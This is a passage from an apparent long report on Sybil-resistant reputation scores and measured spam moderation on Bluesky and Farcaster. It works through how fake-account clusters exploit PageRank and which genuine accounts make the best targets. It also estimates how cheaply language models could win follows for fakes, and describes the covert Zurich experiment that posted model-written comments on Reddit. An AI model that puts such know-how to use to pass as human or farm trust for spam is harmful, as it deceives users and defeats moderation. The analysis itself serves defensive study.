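A reputation function uses the follow graph to give every account a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of follows, not on how the accounts are labelled. Follower count is a symmetric function. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function is Sybilproof.

To see why, suppose scores depend only on the pattern of follows, and Ana has a higher score than Max. Max uses fake accounts to copy the entire network, including every follow and a fake Ana. The network now has two identical halves, so Ana and the fake Ana must have the same score. Max therefore controls an account as reputable as someone who used to outrank him.

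An attacker doesn't need to copy an entire network of 40 million accounts, which would be impractical. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric functions fail even if the attacker can add only one account. The standard is high, because any improvement in an attacker's rank, however small, is a failure. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) relaxes this standard and analyzes how much an attacker could gain.

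The theorem doesn't apply to scores calculated from a particular account, such as the reader's own. Max's copy contains a fake reader too, but the calculation starts from the real one, and no chain of follows leads from the real reader into the copy. Every account in the copy therefore scores zero until a genuine account follows one of the fakes.

Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from a starting account are Sybilproof. The simplest such score is distance from the reader, which ranks closer accounts higher. Every path from the reader to Max's fakes enters his group through an account that a genuine user follows, so no fake can be closer than Max was when he had all those followers himself. He also can't increase the distance to anyone who is closer than he is, because the shortest path to that person doesn't run through him.

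Flow-based scores treat each expression of trust as a pipe of limited capacity. An account's score is the maximum flow that can reach it from the reader. If an attacker merged all their fake accounts into one, it would receive at least as much flow as any of them did separately, so no fake account can score higher than the attacker would with a single account.

Max can still overtake others by withdrawing trust. Suppose the reader trusts Max with 10 units and Ana with 5, and Max trusts Ana with 10. Ana scores 15 and Max scores 10. If Max stops trusting Ana, her score drops to 5 and he passes her. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as protecting scores but not ranks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that it protects both, but they define an attack as adding accounts and links, which excludes withdrawing trust.

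For a spam filter, the more serious gap is that these guarantees apply to each fake account separately. Stannat and colleagues point out that under maximum flow, the fakes' combined score can grow without limit. Filtering by distance has the same weakness. Under Secure Scuttlebutt's three-step rule, if a reader follows someone who follows a spammer, and the spammer follows a million fakes, all of them are visible to the reader because each is three steps away.

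### PageRank from one reader's position

PageRank, which Google's founders designed to rank web pages, spreads a fixed total of reputation over a network. On a social network, the score is based on a walker who moves at random between accounts. At each step, the walker moves to one of the accounts that the current account follows with probability 0.85, the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to an account chosen at random from the whole network. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

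Because the jumps can land anywhere, every new account receives some baseline weight before anyone follows it. Suppose a network has N genuine accounts and k fakes that follow only one another. A walker who lands on a fake stays among the fakes until the next jump, so together the fakes hold at least k/(N + k) of the total reputation. The average fake therefore scores at least as high as the average account. If the network has a million genuine accounts, an attacker who creates a million fakes holds at least half of all the reputation, even if no genuine account follows any of them.

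A spammer can raise an account's PageRank score with just one extra account. If the two accounts follow only each other, a random walker that reaches one of them moves back and forth between them until its next jump. Hopcroft and Sheldon report that this can multiply a PageRank score by three or four. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* notes that web spammers can spread the price of one domain name over many sites. A spammer with a Mastodon server or a PDS can spread that price over any number of accounts.

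EigenTrust, designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, applies nearly the same calculation to ratings. Each participant divides one unit of trust among those who have supplied good files. A participant's score is the sum of the trust others give it, weighted by their scores, and the program recalculates until the scores settle. To stop a colluding group from trapping the trust, EigenTrust sends the jumps to a short list of participants whom the designers or founders already trust. Stannat and colleagues object that a system with such a list isn't fully distributed, because somebody has to choose the names.

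Personalised PageRank starts from the reader, and all jumps return there, so an account has a nonzero score only if a chain of follows leads from the reader to it. Some of Nostr's trust-scoring services offer scores of this type, whereas Neynar's score for a Farcaster account is the same for every viewer.

Suppose that, from the bicycle owner's position, a genuine account holds 0.001 of all the trust. It follows 100 accounts, one of which is fake. The fake account belongs to a cluster of fakes that follow only one another, and no other genuine account follows any of them. At each step the cluster receives

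0.85 × 0.001 / 100 = 0.0000085

from outside. It keeps 85% of what it already has and loses the rest to jumps. If x is the cluster's total score, the gains and losses balance when

x = 0.85x + 0.0000085

which gives x = 0.0000085 / 0.15, or about 0.000057. The number of fakes doesn't appear in the calculation, so this is the maximum for a cluster of ten accounts or ten million. Any follows from the fakes back to genuine accounts would only drain trust from the cluster.

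If the bicycle owner's app shows replies only from accounts that score at least 0.000001, at most 49 of the cluster's ten million accounts can pass. The cluster has enough trust for 56 if it is divided evenly, but the account with the genuine follower always holds at least 0.0000085, which leaves less for the others.

The result depends heavily on which account mistakenly follows the fake. If an account holding 0.00001 of the trust follows 100 accounts including the fake, the cluster gets at most 0.00000057, which is too little for even one fake to pass. An account that follows 10,000 others gives each a hundredth as much trust as it would if it followed 100. An attacker's best target is therefore an account that the reader's circle trusts highly and that follows few others.

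Hopcroft and Sheldon proposed a variant that blocks the two-account trick. They score an account by the probability that a walker reaches it before the next jump. An account's own follows can't affect that probability because they matter only after the walker arrives. The account can still pass trust to fakes, but the total is at most its score divided by the chance of a jump, or 6.7 times its score if that chance is 0.15. When all jumps go to accounts the reader already trusts, creating more accounts doesn't raise this limit.

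Limiting the score doesn't by itself limit the spam, because 49 accounts can post without limit. Stannat and colleagues make the same point about file sharing. Personalised PageRank scores can't total more than 1, but an attacker can keep getting files from peers who serve anyone with a high enough score. A network needs a cap on what each passing account may do, or moderators who remove it.

The filter also hides honest people. A genuine newcomer whom nobody follows scores zero, the same as a fake, and has to find followers before getting through. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of its value would admit people with weaker connections to the reader, but also up to ten times as many fakes from the same cluster.

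### What one attack edge buys

The follow in the example was an attack edge, a link from a genuine user to a fake account. Two well-known defences limit how many fakes an attacker can get accepted per attack edge. Both assume mutual friendships instead of one-way follows.

SybilLimit, from 2008, needs no central operator. Each user's software runs many short random walks through the friendship network and records the last friendship each walk crosses. To check a stranger, it looks for a match between the stranger's list of last friendships and its own. Walks from genuine users soon spread across the whole genuine network, so two long lists will almost certainly share an entry, for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday. Walks from fake accounts can reach the genuine network only across attack edges, and fixed routing rules limit how many different last friendships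 they can reach through each attack edge. Another rule limits how many strangers the software accepts through any one last friendship.

In a network of n genuine users, SybilLimit accepts on the order of log n fake accounts per attack edge. This number grows slowly with n, so a network a thousand times larger isn't much easier to attack. In experiments with a million users, SybilLimit accepted about 200 times fewer fake accounts than its predecessor, SybilGuard.

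SybilRank, from 2012, is for an operator that can see the whole network. It gives some trust to accounts that staff know to be genuine and lets the trust spread from friend to friend. It stops after roughly log n rounds, before much of the trust has crossed into the fake region. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. About log n fakes per attack edge can rank among the genuine accounts, and the rest rank at the bottom, where staff can inspect them.

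Both guarantees assume that the genuine network has no narrow passages between communities, so a short random walk can reach any part of it, and that attack edges are scarce. SybilLimit's guarantee requires the number of attack edges to stay well below n/log n, which for a million users is in the tens of thousands. If one user in ten accepts a single fake friend, there are 100,000 attack edges and the guarantee no longer applies. In 2008 it was plausible that people would rarely befriend a stranger's fake account. Following somebody on Bluesky or Nostr is a much smaller commitment, because the follower shares nothing private and can unfollow at any time.

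### How fake accounts make friends

Researchers tested this assumption on Renren, then one of China's largest social networks, in a study published in 2011. They built a detector from accounts that Renren had confirmed as fake, used it to catch more than 100,000 others, and examined 560,000 that the company had caught itself. The fakes didn't form the tight clusters that the theory predicted. Most had no links to other fakes, and the links that did exist were mostly accidental. The fakes had sent friend requests to ordinary users, who accepted about a quarter of them, compared with nearly four-fifths of requests from genuine accounts.

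This undermines the guarantees more than mere carelessness among users would. If ten fakes have to share one attack edge, they form a cluster that can be detected from the network's structure, but if every fake has dozens of genuine friends, there is no cluster, and a limit of log n fakes per attack edge permits more fakes than anyone has created. However, Renren didn't use these defences, so the fakes' owners had no reason to link them together or to avoid doing so. The study shows that genuine friends were easy to get, but not how attackers would have responded to a defence.

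Viswanath and colleagues raised a different objection in 2010, after comparing several of these defences and finding that all of them worked by detecting the community around a trusted account. A group of genuine users with few links to that community, perhaps because they speak another language, therefore looks much like a cluster of fakes. Networks divided into distinct communities are also easier to attack, because a fake account that befriends users close to the trusted account can be counted as part of its community.

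Alvisi and colleagues accepted much of this in 2013 and proposed a more modest goal, which was to give each user a list of nearby accounts that are probably genuine rather than sort the whole network into genuine and fake. They recommended a method based on personalised PageRank, which comes with a proof. They also argued for combining it with other methods, so that a filter for suspicious behaviour removes fakes like Renren's before the graph calculation begins. A local list suits someone deciding which replies to see, but it is less useful to a relay that has to decide whether to store posts for everyone.

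Staff at Tuenti, a large Spanish social network, inspected 200,000 accounts that SybilRank had ranked among the most suspicious and found that about 90% deserved suspension. When they had relied on user reports, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. These figures measure precision, but fakes with many genuine friends would have ranked as less suspicious and escaped inspection, so SybilRank could have missed a large share of fakes without anyone noticing.

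A successor called Íntegro, which Tuenti also tried, drops the assumption that genuine users are equally careful. It predicts which users are likely to accept a fake friend and reduces the weight of all their links before calculating the ranking. An attacker may then have thousands of attack edges that carry very little trust. At Tuenti, Íntegro's precision was up to ten times that of SybilRank, but the method also reduces the trust that these users' genuine friends receive.

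Other papers change the ranking itself. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) treats ranking as a game in which the aim is to resist spam without distorting the order of honest accounts. It finds that the well-studied rankings, including the original PageRank, do badly at one or both. It favours a version of PageRank that calculates personalised scores from several trusted starting points and keeps each account's lowest, so a fake account needs good connections to all of them to rank highly. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) accepts that some fake accounts will gain reputation and reduces how much they gain. Trust loses value with each step from the reader, and loses more if it reaches a group through only one account.

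These changes reduce what an attacker gains from each attack edge, and MeritRank's penalty applies directly to the cluster in the worked example. None of them helps much against a fake account that many real people have independently chosen to follow.

### When a model can win the follows

Language models don't alter any of these proofs, but they may change how hard it is to create an attack edge, which the proofs leave out. Fake accounts on Renren got a quarter of their friend requests accepted before any program could hold a conversation. A model can now reply to thousands of people about their own photographs, refer to what they said last week and answer at any hour.

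As a worked example, suppose one in 200 thoughtful replies leads to a follow (an invented figure), and each follower holds 0.00001 of the trust and follows 100 accounts. About 100 such follows, which would take about 20,000 replies, would bring in enough trust for 56 fakes to pass the threshold.

| Who writes the replies | Cost per reply | Cost of 100 follows | Cost per passing fake |
|---|---|---|---|
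| Paid writer | $0.10 | $2,000 | about $36 |
| One of the best models | $0.0056 | $112 | about $2 |
| Cheap model | $0.00008 | $1.60 | about $0.03 |

These costs are part of c_id, the price of setting up an identity, in the break-even condition for spam. With paid writers, the web of trust acts like a $36 entry fee, which few spammers could recover in 20 posts. With the cheap model, the fee is three cents. The middle row happens to match the $2 identity in the earlier examples. Unlike a registration fee, this fee falls whenever models get cheaper or more likeable. The network could raise the threshold to compensate, but that would also exclude more newcomers.

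A covert experiment on Reddit gives some idea of how people respond to such accounts. University of Zurich researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue with them. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The comments earned 137 deltas, which users award when a comment changes their view. That is about one for every 13 comments, far more than the one in 200 in the example. But people go to that forum to hear from strangers, and awarding a delta isn't the same as following an account and letting its friends' replies through.

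Some follows remain hard to get. A person who follows only colleagues and friends may never follow a pleasant stranger, and in personalised PageRank each of that person's follows carries a lot of trust. Personalisation also forces a spammer to work on one neighbourhood at a time, since follows gained among Brazilian birdwatchers do little to help the spammer reach a cyclist in Leeds. A spammer who pays writers could hardly afford to cultivate every neighbourhood. A spammer with a language model might manage it, but each new account would still need weeks of activity, during which moderators could catch it.

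Networks can also make trust easier to lose. If a reader marks a reply as spam, the software can reduce the weight of the follows through which the sender reached her. The attacker then has to keep getting new attack edges. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that also limits the damage each malicious user can do, even when groups of users have incompatible tastes. That would be useful for filtering slop, since some readers enjoy it. But if accounts are free, an attacker can do more damage by creating more of them.

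People who follow an account don't necessarily mean to vouch that it belongs to a real person. Someone may knowingly follow an AI account that posts good bicycle diagrams, and a web-of-trust filter will count that as a vouch for the account and pass some of its trust to whatever the account follows. A network could ask people to vouch separately, and only for those they have met in person. A language model can't meet anyone in person, but most users would have far fewer vouches than follows, and a genuine stranger would find it even harder to be heard.

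## Measurements of Bluesky's labels, takedowns and blocklists

Most social media companies keep their moderation records private. Bluesky publishes its labels in a log that anyone can download, and its users' blocks are public too, so researchers can count what the filters catch and compare the results with the company's own figures. The log doesn't include spam that the filters miss, so somebody has to read a sample of unlabelled posts to estimate how much there is.

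### How a label hides a reply

A label is a record that names the labeler, the post or account it applies to, and a value such as "spam". The labeler signs it to prevent forgery. Software can issue a label as soon as a post appears in the public stream, or a moderator can issue one after a user complains. The labeler can withdraw a label by publishing a second record that cancels it.

The App View collects the labels and sends them with the posts to the reader's app, which applies each label's default unless the reader has chosen otherwise. Bluesky's labeler hides spam by default but only puts a warning over posts that discriminate against protected groups. As Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* explains, a label on an account covers everything the account posts, while a label on a profile affects little more than its picture.

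A user who reports the bicycle shop's reply chooses which of their labelers receives the report, and Bluesky doesn't require labelers to accept reports.

### Rules, temporary holds and demoted replies

Bluesky detects spam with a rules engine, a program that checks each new event on the network against conditions people have written. A hypothetical rule might label an account as spam if it is less than a day old and sends the same link to 20 people who don't follow it. Bluesky's engine, Osprey, began at the chat company Discord, and ROOST, which builds open-source moderation tools, now maintains it. According to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at services such as Bluesky. Its rules can also call a language model or another classifier, according to the AT Protocol documentation.

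In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) says it focuses automation on spam networks, bots and people evading bans, because technical signals and patterns of behaviour identify them reliably. Language models do little to disguise such patterns. But Bluesky keeps its exact methods private, so outsiders can't tell how many of its spam rules depend on the wording of posts.

When the software detects what may be a large spam attack, it can label an account "needs-review", which limits the account's reach while moderators decide what to do. Agent Sky's *Bluesky Shadowban* describes the effects, based on tests in Bluesky's published code. The account's replies disappear from threads for anyone who doesn't follow it, and the people it replies to, quotes or mentions get no notification. The account's followers and owner still see everything, and the owner has no obvious sign that anything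 has changed. For a new account with no followers, this is as effective as a suspension, whether the account belongs to the bicycle shop or to an honest newcomer.

Agent Sky sells software for gaining followers on Bluesky, so its customers may well receive the needs-review label, but it worked from public records that anyone can check. It downloaded the labels that Bluesky issued on 16 September 2026 and found 2,790 needs-review labels, all on accounts. Of these, 83.5% were set to expire after seven days, 4.3% after one day, and the rest had no expiry date. On the same day, Bluesky cancelled 527 needs-review labels it had issued earlier, presumably often because a moderator had cleared the account. Agent Sky also picked 30 labelled accounts and found two days later that nine no longer existed, as one would expect if many were spammers.

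Bluesky's App View withholds the label from apps, but anyone can look it up in the labeler's public log. A professional spammer can automate that check and switch to another account, while an ordinary person is more likely to spend a week replying to people without realizing they can't see the replies.

Bluesky also uses a milder measure, demotion. Its *Progress Update* (2025), published on 31 October, announced a new model for detecting replies that are toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith. Bluesky ranks the replies it flags lower in threads, search results and notifications. They stay in the thread, but readers who don't follow the author have to click once more to see them. Bluesky was also developing a way to favour replies from people close to the reader's social circle, which resembles the trust scores in the previous section, and planned to test a private "dislike" button.

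After Bluesky introduced the detection, daily reports of anti-social behaviour fell by about 79%. People rarely report replies they haven't seen, so the drop is consistent with the company's claim that users now encounter less abuse, but it doesn't show that people wrote less of it. The figure also excludes spam, which Bluesky counts in a separate category.

### What Bluesky counted in 2025

Bluesky grew from 25.9 million users to 41.4 million in 2025, and users wrote 1.41 billion posts. They submitted 9.97 million reports, of which 2.49 million were about spam. The company applied 761,770 spam labels, 1% of them by hand, and automatically applied the needs-review label to 370,140 accounts.

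Bluesky also made 2.45 million takedowns. About 2.08 million of these removed whole accounts, twice as many as in 2024. Staff made 864,034 takedowns by hand under three policies, which cover spam networks, impersonation and coordinated deception. These were 81% of the manual takedowns that staff attributed to a policy. Bluesky doesn't say how many of the removed accounts belonged to spammers.

The ratio of spam labels to spam reports is not a success rate, because several people can report the same reply and software labels many replies that nobody has reported. Both numbers can rise because spam has increased or because Bluesky's users and software have become better at spotting it.

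The fall in reports during the year looks like better evidence. Bluesky received 50.9% fewer reports of all kinds per thousand monthly users in December than in January. In May, it hired more people to work on bots, spam and other large-scale abuse, which it thinks probably contributed to a significant drop in reports of such abuse from then on.

Bluesky says only that the overall fall in reports potentially indicates a lower density of bad content. Millions of people had joined around the American election in November 2024, and moderators began 2025 with a long backlog. Posts stayed visible while they waited for review, so several people may have reported the same one, which would have inflated the January figure. Clearing the backlog would have reduced reports even if spammers posted as much as before. Late in the year, Bluesky also replaced six reporting categories with 39 and could only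 roughly match older reports to the new categories, which makes comparisons within a category less reliable.

The timing is consistent with the new staff having reduced spam, but several other things changed in the same months, and Bluesky had no comparison group. Counting the spam in random samples of posts from before and after May would be a stronger test.

### An outside audit of the labels

Singh and colleagues, mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, downloaded the 18.3 million labels that Bluesky's service issued in 2025. Of these, 15.7 million were on posts, and the researchers could still retrieve the posts for 10.7 million. Of those 10.7 million labels, 7.4 million were for pornography and 78,077 were for spam.

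The researchers used the time between a post and its label to judge whether software or a person had applied the label. If a service labels thousands of posts within seconds, it is almost certainly using software, while delays of days suggest that a person reviewed the posts. The user's app supplies the time of posting, which can be wrong, so the researchers excluded posts with impossible or suspicious times.

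| Label | Median delay | 95% labelled within | Applied by hand, according to Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 1% |
| Pornography | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds | 1% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 52.3 days | 100% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 58.7 days | 100% |

The delays agree well with the company's account. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) used the same reasoning to treat Bluesky's slow, irregular labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats as human judgments, and tested language models against them. But delay is an imperfect guide to how a label was applied. Bluesky reported that it applied none of its labels for sexual drawings by hand in 2025, yet their median delay was almost 11 days. In its report for the previous year, Bluesky explained that it mostly issued this label after an artist appealed against an automatic one, so a person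 was involved.

Replies made up 99% of the spam posts. At 1.7 seconds, the software acts too quickly to rely on user reports. It can use only the reply's text, any link and existing information about the account. About 58% of the retrieved spam posts contained only text, so the image scanner that finds pornography can't have caught them. By catching spam this quickly, Bluesky can hide a reply before most people read it, and the spammer's effort in writing it is wasted.

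To measure precision, the researchers took 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 from each of nine categories. Two of the researchers judged every post separately, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the posts harmful, which is the precision of 0.837. The nine categories covered sexual images, gore, self-harm, rudeness, intolerance and threats, but not spam, so the figure does not measure how often Bluesky's spam labels are right.

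The 0.837 figure is an average that counts each of those categories equally, so it is not the share of all their labels that were correct. The judges agreed with every pornography label but with only 51% of the labels for rudeness. Weighting the categories by how often Bluesky used them gives a precision of about 95%, mostly because pornography labels are so common. Precision was 71.5% for replies and 90.9% for posts that started a thread. The judges saw each reply without the conversation around it, so some of the labels they rejected may have been correct.

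To measure recall, they judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled six of them (22%), but with so few posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. All six labels were of kinds that software applies. Bluesky had missed all 17 posts of the kinds it leaves to people, which is unsurprising, since moderators mostly look at what users report.

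This doesn't measure spam filtering either, because spam is a matter of quantity. A judge who reads one friendly reply with a link can't tell that its author sent the same reply to 500 other people. A proper test would sample accounts and examine all their posts.

In another experiment, the researchers studied why the software misses some images. For each of 336 labelled image posts, they found the most similar unlabelled one among 40 million posts. They judged that 36 of these matches were harmful posts that Bluesky had missed. In 22 cases, the image classifier had detected something, but its score was below a fixed threshold in Bluesky's published rules. In the other 14, it had detected something that no rule covered. The experiment didn't test spam rules, but they can fail in similar ways, for instance if a spammer sends 19 replies an hour and the rule requires 20.

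### Where the missing spam went

Bluesky counted 761,770 spam labels in 2025, while Singh and colleagues analysed 78,077 spam posts. Part of the difference is that Bluesky also counts labels on accounts, of which the log contained 113,576. Most of the rest comes from posts that no longer existed when the researchers tried to collect them, either because users had deleted them or because the account's data was gone, as happens when a server removes a spammer.

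If the company's total is right, Bluesky put about 648,000 spam labels on individual posts, and the researchers recovered only 12% of those posts, compared with about two-thirds of the posts labelled as pornography. The median of 1.7 seconds and the 99% share of replies therefore apply only to the spam that survived. If Bluesky removes the worst spammers, those posts are probably the milder or more doubtful cases.

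When the researchers grouped the surviving posts by subject, they found mostly political and activist material, including protests against authoritarian governments and urgent humanitarian appeals. Some of this may be real spam, such as the same request for donations left under hundreds of strangers' posts, and some may come from sincere people who posted more often than a rule allowed. We can't tell how much of each there is without judging individual accounts.

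When Bluesky withdrew a mistaken spam label, it typically did so about a month and a half after the post appeared, when hardly anyone was still reading the thread. For self-harm labels, the typical delay was 21 hours.

Bluesky says it applied the needs-review label to 370,140 accounts, but Singh and colleagues found only 213,927 such labels in the log. Lost posts can't explain this second gap, and neither source gives a reason for it.

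### Who gets blocked

Users can also filter accounts themselves. For *Open or Blocked Skies?* (2026), Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues collected the public data of all 34 million Bluesky users in April 2025, including 119 million individual blocks. One user in eight had blocked somebody, and 27.6% had been blocked.

The study reports that blocking affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content, meaning that accounts with at least one blocker wrote 90.2% of all posts. If one person blocks a journalist with 100,000 followers, all the journalist's posts count as affected, although only that person has stopped seeing them. Half of the blocked users had just one blocker, and individual blocks affected only 0.7% of existing follows.

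Only 2.5% of users subscribed to a blocklist, but each subscriber blocks everyone on the list, so the lists produced 16 billion pairs of a blocker and a blocked account. The 100 most popular lists, which 79 people had created, accounted for two-thirds of all subscriptions. When a list's owner adds an account, every subscriber automatically blocks it.

Relatively few people used lists against spam. Of the 15 lists with the most subscribers, six were political and had 721,792 subscriptions in total. Three others listed spammers and content scrapers and had 215,746. The 15 lists with the most members were mostly automatic collections of suspected fake or pornographic accounts. They contained 1.6 million entries but had fewer than 50,000 subscriptions.

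Blocked users tended to be prominent. People on blocklists had written 348 posts on average, compared with five for people whom nobody had blocked, and had 77 times as many followers. They also wrote more insults and obscenities, even when compared with unblocked accounts of similar visibility. A program to predict who would be blocked relied mostly on followers, likes and posts. Programs trained on particular lists did much better and relied more on what people wrote. *Self-moderation in the Decentralized Era* (Bono, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a few features of an account's behaviour predict blocking well, even after allowing for activity. *Who's Blocking Whom?* (2026) tries to predict which user will block which account.

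Counting blocks is a poor way to find spammers. A well-known columnist gets thousands of blocks, while a new account that sends one scam link may disappear before anyone blocks it. Of the 950,404 accounts that Bluesky had taken down by April 2025, 61.5% had been on a blocklist or had been blocked by at least one user. The other 38.5% had neither, so blocks could not have helped Bluesky find them.

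Sokoto and colleagues suspect that the anti-spam lists contain errors because some of the accounts on them had never posted. The same was true of 31.7% of blocklisted accounts overall. But accounts that never post can still be fake. Post-X Society's *BlueSky botnet buster* (2026) describes an open server set up as a trap, where 223 fake accounts registered and followed other users without posting.

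### Can users choose a different filter?

In principle, Bluesky's users have a lot of choice, since they can add other labelers or switch apps. By April 2025, independent labelers had issued 34.5 million labels, nearly three times as many as Bluesky itself had.

Users can add filters more easily than they can remove Bluesky's. They can tell the app to show posts labelled as spam, but they can't restore accounts that Bluesky has taken down or see replies from strangers labelled needs-review. The App View filters out those replies before they reach the app, so switching to another app that uses the same App View doesn't help. In its *Community Guidelines*, Bluesky encourages people to create their own moderation tools but reserves the final decision about any post or account for itself.

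An independent labeler also has less power than Bluesky's own. If the bicycle owner subscribes to one that flags the shop's reply, she stops seeing it, but her friends can still click on the link. A few days after the company announced reply demotion, Paul Frazee wrote in a post on pfrazee that labelers end up "acting only as a personal filter". He was interested in letting users appoint a labeler whose decisions would apply to everyone reading the replies to their posts. He explained that, after painful conflicts over some early labelers, Bluesky had deliberately not made independent ones easier to find.

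Labeler subscriptions are private, so outsiders can't count how many people have chosen another filter. Only 2.5% of users subscribe to blocklists, which suggests that few use optional tools. Frazee acknowledged that people often don't know about these tools, and thought the existing option to accept replies only from followers may work best against bad replies. He wondered whether it should be the default, but felt that this would be more aggressive than the measures the company had just announced.

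For ordinary spam, a strong default is easy to justify, because hardly anyone wants scam links and new users are unlikely to look for a labeler on their first day. But it is risky for the same company to control the default for everything else. Tech Policy Press' *Composable Moderation May Protect Bluesky from Political Pressure* argues that governments and powerful users can pressure a network more easily if one company sets its rules. Bluesky already runs separate labelers for five countries to comply with local law, and users there can't turn them off. In 2025, these labelers issued only 115 labels, including some on posts that criticised Turkey's government.

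Bluesky's labeler is still central after the changes in 2026. The rules in force in November still dated from September 2025. Bluesky may be using its temporary hold more often, since it applied 2,790 needs-review labels on one day in September 2026, compared with an average of about 1,000 a day in 2025, though that day could have been unusual.

Groups may soon be able to remove spammers themselves. AT Protocol's *Moderation in Spaces* (Jim Ray, November 2026) describes "spaces", smaller areas of the network whose operators decide who can take part. A group's moderators can label a spammer and then expel the account for every member, which independent labelers can't do on the wider network. Spaces were only entering a public test, so there is no evidence yet on how well this works.

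Users are also starting to learn more about decisions that affect them. *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026) announced a page in the Bluesky app where people can follow their reports, see actions against their account and appeal. Previously, the company sent emails about only the most serious decisions and couldn't contact people whose accounts were on independent servers, so someone whose reply was wrongly labelled as spam might never have found out. The inbox, which opened as a test on 30 October, will notify people about labels on their posts. The announcement doesn't mention needs-review.

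## Measurements of Farcaster's fees, token rewards and account scores

A Farcaster account costs money to open and can also earn money, so a spammer's costs and earnings differ from those on Bluesky. Merkle built the network and ran its main app until January 2026, when Rish and Manan (2026) announced in *Neynar is acquiring Farcaster* that Neynar, which already sold software tools to other Farcaster developers, would take over both. By November, the independent app Quilcast was connecting to Hypersnap, which it describes as the Farcaster network of another organisation, Quilibrium. Fortune (2026) wrote that Farcaster had never built a meaningful audience beyond "an army of bots" and a small group of investors, but didn't estimate how many bots there were.

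### The price of an account

Registering a Farcaster account cost $7 when the network launched in October 2023, and Neynar's page on the contracts still gives that price. Three cuts brought it down to $2 by August 2024. People paid a few dollars for most of the network's history, but Quilcast now asks newcomers to send about 20 cents, which covers the account, a signing key and a username.

The fee was always partly a way to ration disk space. In *FIP-12*, one of the network's improvement proposals, Farcaster co-founder Varun Srinivasan described a limit of 200,000 storage units, about 20 gigabytes in all, at $5 a year each. The fee would stop people from broadcasting endless junk, and server operators would know from the limit how much space they needed. A later proposal, the *FIP* on storage redenomination, called for the cut to 20 cents and attributed the old price to servers that could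 handle only so many users. It set a long-term target of about five cents, roughly what it costs an app to verify a phone number. At that price, apps could pay the fee for newcomers who passed a check for fake accounts, and the check would then do most of the filtering.

A fee based on storage costs falls as servers improve, whether or not spam becomes less profitable. If moderators remove a spammer after 20 posts, the launch fee adds 35 cents to the cost of each post, compared with one cent for today's fee.

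The fee buys a unit of storage, which holds 100 posts, 200 reactions and 200 follows, according to Neynar. An older help page, Warpcast's *Storage*, gave the limit as 5,000 messages. Once an account is full, the servers delete its oldest messages, which limits how many fake likes a seller can keep in place with each account. An account can like a post only once, so 1,000 fake likes on one post require 1,000 accounts, which would have cost $7,000 at launch and cost $200 now. The seller can use the same accounts on other posts. If each account keeps 200 likes in place, a like costs a tenth of a cent at the current fee.

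### What an account could earn

Farcaster has no official token, but anyone can create a token and decide who receives it. To study the results, Yang and colleagues ran two Farcaster servers and copied everything on the network up to 27 April 2025, including 165 million posts and replies. They found 574,829 accounts with a linked cryptocurrency wallet, or 64% of all valid accounts. They matched these accounts to 87.7 million token transfers on the Base blockchain, where most of the trading took place, so they could see what people posted before and after they were paid.

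The largest programme paid in a token called DEGEN. A user nominated someone by replying to a post with a message such as "100 $DEGEN", and the organisers added up the nominations each month. In the first seven months of 2024, the programme gave 47,748 accounts tokens worth about $49.6 million. The median recipient got $111 and the top recipient got $492,133. Opening an account usually cost $3 to $5 at the time. Yang and colleagues valued the tokens at their price on the day recipients received them. Recipients as a group couldn't have collected the full amount, because the price would have dropped if everyone had tried to sell.

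MOXIE, another token, paid people according to a published formula that gave points for posting, replying and locking up MOXIE tokens. The median recipient got $1.95. Farcaster's own programme, which began in February 2025, paid recipients $1 to $300 a week in USDC, a token worth one dollar. Three-quarters of them got the $1 minimum, which would cover five registrations at today's fee.

Under the break-even condition, an ordinary spammer earns money only if a reader responds, but a farmer doesn't need to persuade any readers if a formula awards tokens for replies. The text only has to be relevant and grammatical, and a language model can write it for almost nothing. Nominations are harder to earn from strangers, but somebody with 50 accounts can have them nominate one another.

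### Registrations after three fee cuts

Farcaster's fee fell from $7 to $5 in December 2023, to $3 in January 2024 and to $2 in August 2024. Yang and colleagues found no significant rise in daily registrations after any of the cuts and concluded that the exact fee hardly mattered to new users. Registrations did jump when DEGEN's organisers announced giveaways and when new tokens became popular. Only one event unrelated to tokens had a comparable effect, a $150 million investment in Farcaster that followed an advertising campaign.

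That reading is reasonable, but nobody knows how many people would have registered if the price had stayed the same. The second price cut came at almost the same time as the launch of small apps that run inside posts, and the third came close to the launch of MOXIE. The servers also recorded 7 November 2023 as the registration date for every account registered before then, which leaves only about a month of usable data before the first cut.

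It is also unclear from registrations how many of the new accounts belonged to spammers. Still, if the $7 fee had been keeping out many spammers who were willing to pay $2, registrations should have risen noticeably when the fee fell. They didn't, which fits the size of the rewards, since someone who hopes to collect $111 per account has little reason to care about saving $5.

The tenfold fee cut, to 20 cents, could have a different effect, because a spammer who earns a cent a post would recover the fee even if moderators removed the account after 20 posts. The data end too early to show whether more spammers joined.

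### Did rewards improve what people wrote?

To find out how rewards changed behaviour, Yang and colleagues matched each person who had received one with someone who hadn't, but whose account was about as old and who had been posting, replying, liking and following at similar rates. They then compared how much each group's activity changed between the four weeks before the recipient's first reward and the four weeks after. For example, if recipients went from three posts a week to five while their matches went from three to four, the estimated effect of the reward would be one extra post a week.

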